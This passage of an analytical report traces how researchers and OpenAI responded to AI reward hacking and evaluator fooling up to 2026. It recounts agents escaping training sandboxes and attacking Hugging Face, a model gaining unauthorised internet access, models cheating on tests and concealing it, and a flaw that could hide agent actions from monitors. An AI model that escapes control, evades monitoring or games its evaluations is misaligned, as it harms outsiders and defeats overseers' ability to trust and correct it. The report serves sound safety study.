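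OpenAI had responded differently to an earlier sign of trouble. Rogero, drawing on a presentation by OpenAI staff, writes that OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system for more than two months before the system crashed in early July and the company noticed. OpenAI revoked the access the models had gained, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. METR didn't investigate these earlier events, but if Rogero's account is right, OpenAI first treated them as a fault to repair, as most experimenters had done with the early cases.

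### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring would add about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training".

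A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI's own agents had tried to break out of the strengthened environments and OpenAI had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

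The September incident seems to have done much less harm than the July attack, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work after it. Perhaps the July attack had made a worse outcome easy to imagine, which fits the research on near misses. OpenAI's models had also become more capable by then, so a similar failure could have done more harm.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the July attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The system also flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September result is better evidence because OpenAI already knew about the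 July attack when it built the system.

Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check the repairs. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. METR has also called for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of the questions METR wants answered, including whether an agent took active steps to deceive people and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

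In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that the new version puts faithfulness to human intent ahead of following instructions literally. The document's first principle is now the opposite of specification gaming, in which a model follows its instructions literally but not as intended. OpenAI conceded that its current models don't yet fully live up to the document.

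RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety") describes a publication from 3 December in which OpenAI warned that models can recognise the patterns of a test and adjust their answers to score higher. But OpenAI had also found that models which reason more about how they will be judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. As in the absent-supervisor problem, behaviour differed between the test and the real task, but these models behaved better outside the test, unlike Ofria's organisms, which had behaved better during it.

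### What the safety policies cover

Developers now publish policies that specify in advance what would make them hold back a model or stop developing it. These policies set real alarm conditions, far more specific than anything Bostrom or Yudkowsky offered, but they were written mostly about a different danger.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the usual condition for halting development is that dangerous capabilities appear before adequate safeguards exist. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold can't be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. Under such rules, a model could fool every evaluator without triggering any restriction, as long as nobody thought it capable of serious harm.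 GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded among public models, yet METR judged that it didn't reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Evaluator fooling also makes capability thresholds less reliable, because developers use tests to decide whether a model has crossed one. Developers often say in their policies that they intend to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities. That commitment addresses the problem Ofria had with his speed test, but it only calls for thorough testing and doesn't make a model's deception a reason to stop.

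OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new rules in California and the European Union, includes harmful manipulation among the risks it covers. That category might cover a model that misleads the people judging it. But the framework lists manipulation alongside cyber attacks and similar threats, so it is unlikely to cover a robot hand that only appeared to hold an object.

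OpenAI moved closer to a suitable condition after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, commits the company to tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and was published with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. Later that month, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, evidence that a model was fooling its tests would count heavily against continuing the run. OpenAI called its proposals initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage from research to public release, with alignment testing at the internal-use stage.

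METR has come closest to stating what should raise alarm about evaluator fooling. In 2025 it wrote that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, it would need to check more carefully whether developers had really solved the problem. Its report on GPT-5.6 Sol made the same point more strongly.

### Curiosities and bugs in 2026

Some researchers still respond to evaluator fooling much as Weimer and Ofria did. AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary system in which a language model, rather than random chance, proposes the changes to each program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, calls the system's reward hacks "particularly ingenious" and a frequent cause of failed experiments. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant. Users spend a lot of effort closing such loopholes, with help from a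 second AI agent that looks for common ones before each experiment starts.

*Tmax* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to use a computer's command line, mentions reward hacking in an appendix. A light check of a small model found two clear cases. In one, the model wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this, but later submitted it anyway, which would have surprised readers in 2018. In the other, it couldn't do the task and tried to fool the program that checked the result. Both attempts scored zero, so *Tmax* notes that they didn't affect the results and leaves the matter to future work.

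Recent work still draws on the old collections. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues take their definition of specification gaming from Krakovna and colleagues, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reuses the AI Safety Gridworlds with language models as the agents. Rogero begins with the circling boat, the hovering hand and the robot that slid along the ground, and presents them as the first stage of a progression that ends in coordinated cyber attacks. In his account the early cases were a warning, though he also says that such simple systems found their tricks "more or less by accident".

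Serious writing still contains humour too. Rogero's review explains that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins because a reward model meant to encourage a nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them. In July 2026, Mowshowitz discussed unwanted behaviour by an internal OpenAI model in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, under the heading "A Funny Thing Happened Outside Of The Sandbox". He also wrote that "the correct amount of alarm is not zero", and called the situation both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong, because everything was going as its users had predicted. Press coverage still describes such behaviour as cheating, as Kotaku did in 2018 when it told stories about Sonic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that the model "cheats a lot", but it does so to explain why an important measurement failed.

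### Separating framing from everything else

| Case | Presentation | What was at stake | Evidence of purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early cases | From comic to plain technical notes | Results of one experiment | None | Repair the test, or propose a repair |
| METR on o3 | Sober, "annoying" | Validity of METR's tests | o3 said its plan went against the user's intentions | Exclude the runs, warn developers |
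| Baker and colleagues | Safety research | Training of reasoning models | Plans in the chain of thought | Monitor reasoning, but be careful about penalising it |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Safety research | Behaviour on other tasks | Deception and sabotage | Inoculation prompting |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Sober, partly reassured | Judging a flagship model | Attempts to conceal misbehaviour | Treat the measurement as unreliable |
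| METR on Hugging Face | Incident investigation | Security of an outside company | Detailed reasoning about the scorer | Pauses, monitoring, new rules |

Down the table, the response grows with the stakes and the evidence of purpose. The systems also became more capable, companies gave them more to do, and the public paid more attention to AI. Because all of these changed together, comparing 2018 with 2026 can't show how much the amusing presentation contributed to the earlier calm.

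Comparisons within 2026 are more useful. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. METR and OpenAI both already had evidence that the model cheated often and sometimes tried to hide it, and METR had presented this soberly. OpenAI kept using Sol, which was among the models it was testing in July. The pauses came only after agents had attacked another company. The model, the organisation describing it and the readable reasoning were much the same in both cases, so the harm to an outsider probably made more difference to the reaction than wording or evidence of intent. But in July hundreds of agents had also worked together, which would have been alarming even if they had harmed nobody.

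The AlphaEvolve and Tmax cases support the same conclusion. Their language models' tricks were at least as clever as GenProg's, and AI safety was constantly in the news that year. Their users and developers stayed calm, apparently because they lost only some time or a few benchmark points to the cheating. However, people who choose to write about training methods may be less inclined to worry than people who choose to work at METR.

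The framing also changed in response to events. Dharna and colleagues' sequel has Lehman, Clune and Krakovna among its co-authors, bringing together people behind both of the main 2018 collections. Although its title is a joke from *Jurassic Park* and one of its 26 anecdotes involves a game-playing agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations to feign success, the abstract describes the cases as "particularly important for the safety of future AI systems". The introduction warns that nobody can guarantee the safe deployment of AI if it can get around guardrails in creative ways. The sequel was written for readers who had seen language models cheat, rather than for sceptical biologists, so its more serious tone may be a result of growing concern as much as a cause of it.
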